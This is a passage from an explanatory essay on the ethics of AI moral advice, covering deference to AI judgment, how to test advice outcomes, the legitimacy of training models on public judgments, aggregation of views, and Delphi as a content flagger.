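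To use the model as an adviser, the daughter has to give its conclusion some weight. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI's output as one reason among others rather than a replacement for their own judgment, even when the AI is more accurate than human experts. Among other benefits, this keeps people from losing their own expertise. Limiting the AI's influence in this way may be hard, though. The skeptical essay in Scientific American cites a 2023 study in which people who read a model's moral advice thought it had not swayed them, yet they were more likely to do what it recommended than people who had not read it.

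Testing advice properly would mean following people after they act on it. Researchers could randomly assign people with real dilemmas to get a model's advice, a person's advice or none. A year later, they could ask those people and the others affected how things turned out. Judging the outcomes would still involve moral opinions, but people who disagree about lying to the father could agree that he was worse off if he stopped trusting his family.

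Decisions made on other people's behalf need the strongest justification, because those people may reasonably disagree and have no choice about the result. Schuster and Kilov point out that people can have two kinds of reason to accept a decision they dislike. One is that the decision-maker probably knows better, as a surgeon does. The other is political, as when people accept the result of an election they lost because the procedure was fair.

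Schuster and Kilov argue that training a model on the public's judgments doesn't provide the political reason for trusting the model, even though it looks democratic. In a referendum on whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list, voters can debate the proposal and know what they are voting for. If a model instead learns from people's answers to many transplant cases, none of them knows what rule will emerge or how their own answers affected it. Letting the public choose written principles isn't enough either. Voters might agree that an AI system should put the common good first, and then find that a system that advises judges recommends long prison terms for minor drug offenses.

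Choosing how to combine people's views is also a moral choice. Suppose 55 people out of 100 mildly favor a care home's policy of telling comforting lies and 45 strongly object. The policy passes under a majority vote. If each strong objection counts three times as much as a mild preference, the objectors win by 135 to 55. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's opinions in this way only moves the underlying moral question elsewhere, often out of sight.

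Schuster and Kilov model their own proposal on public health officials and other unelected people who already make controversial decisions. They suggest that people can accept these decisions because elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasonable justifications that others can challenge. They want AI systems to meet both conditions, and they insist that a system's justification reflect how it actually reached its decision. Otherwise the system would resemble "the clever but unprincipled lawyer", who can defend any conclusion after the fact.

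The existing evidence is much more relevant to automated tasks that involve only settled cases. For example, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a system like Delphi could alert a human when another program encounters something like a call for violence. Agreement on settled cases is close to the right test for such a system, provided that the test cases resemble those it will encounter and that its designers count missed dangers separately from false alarms.
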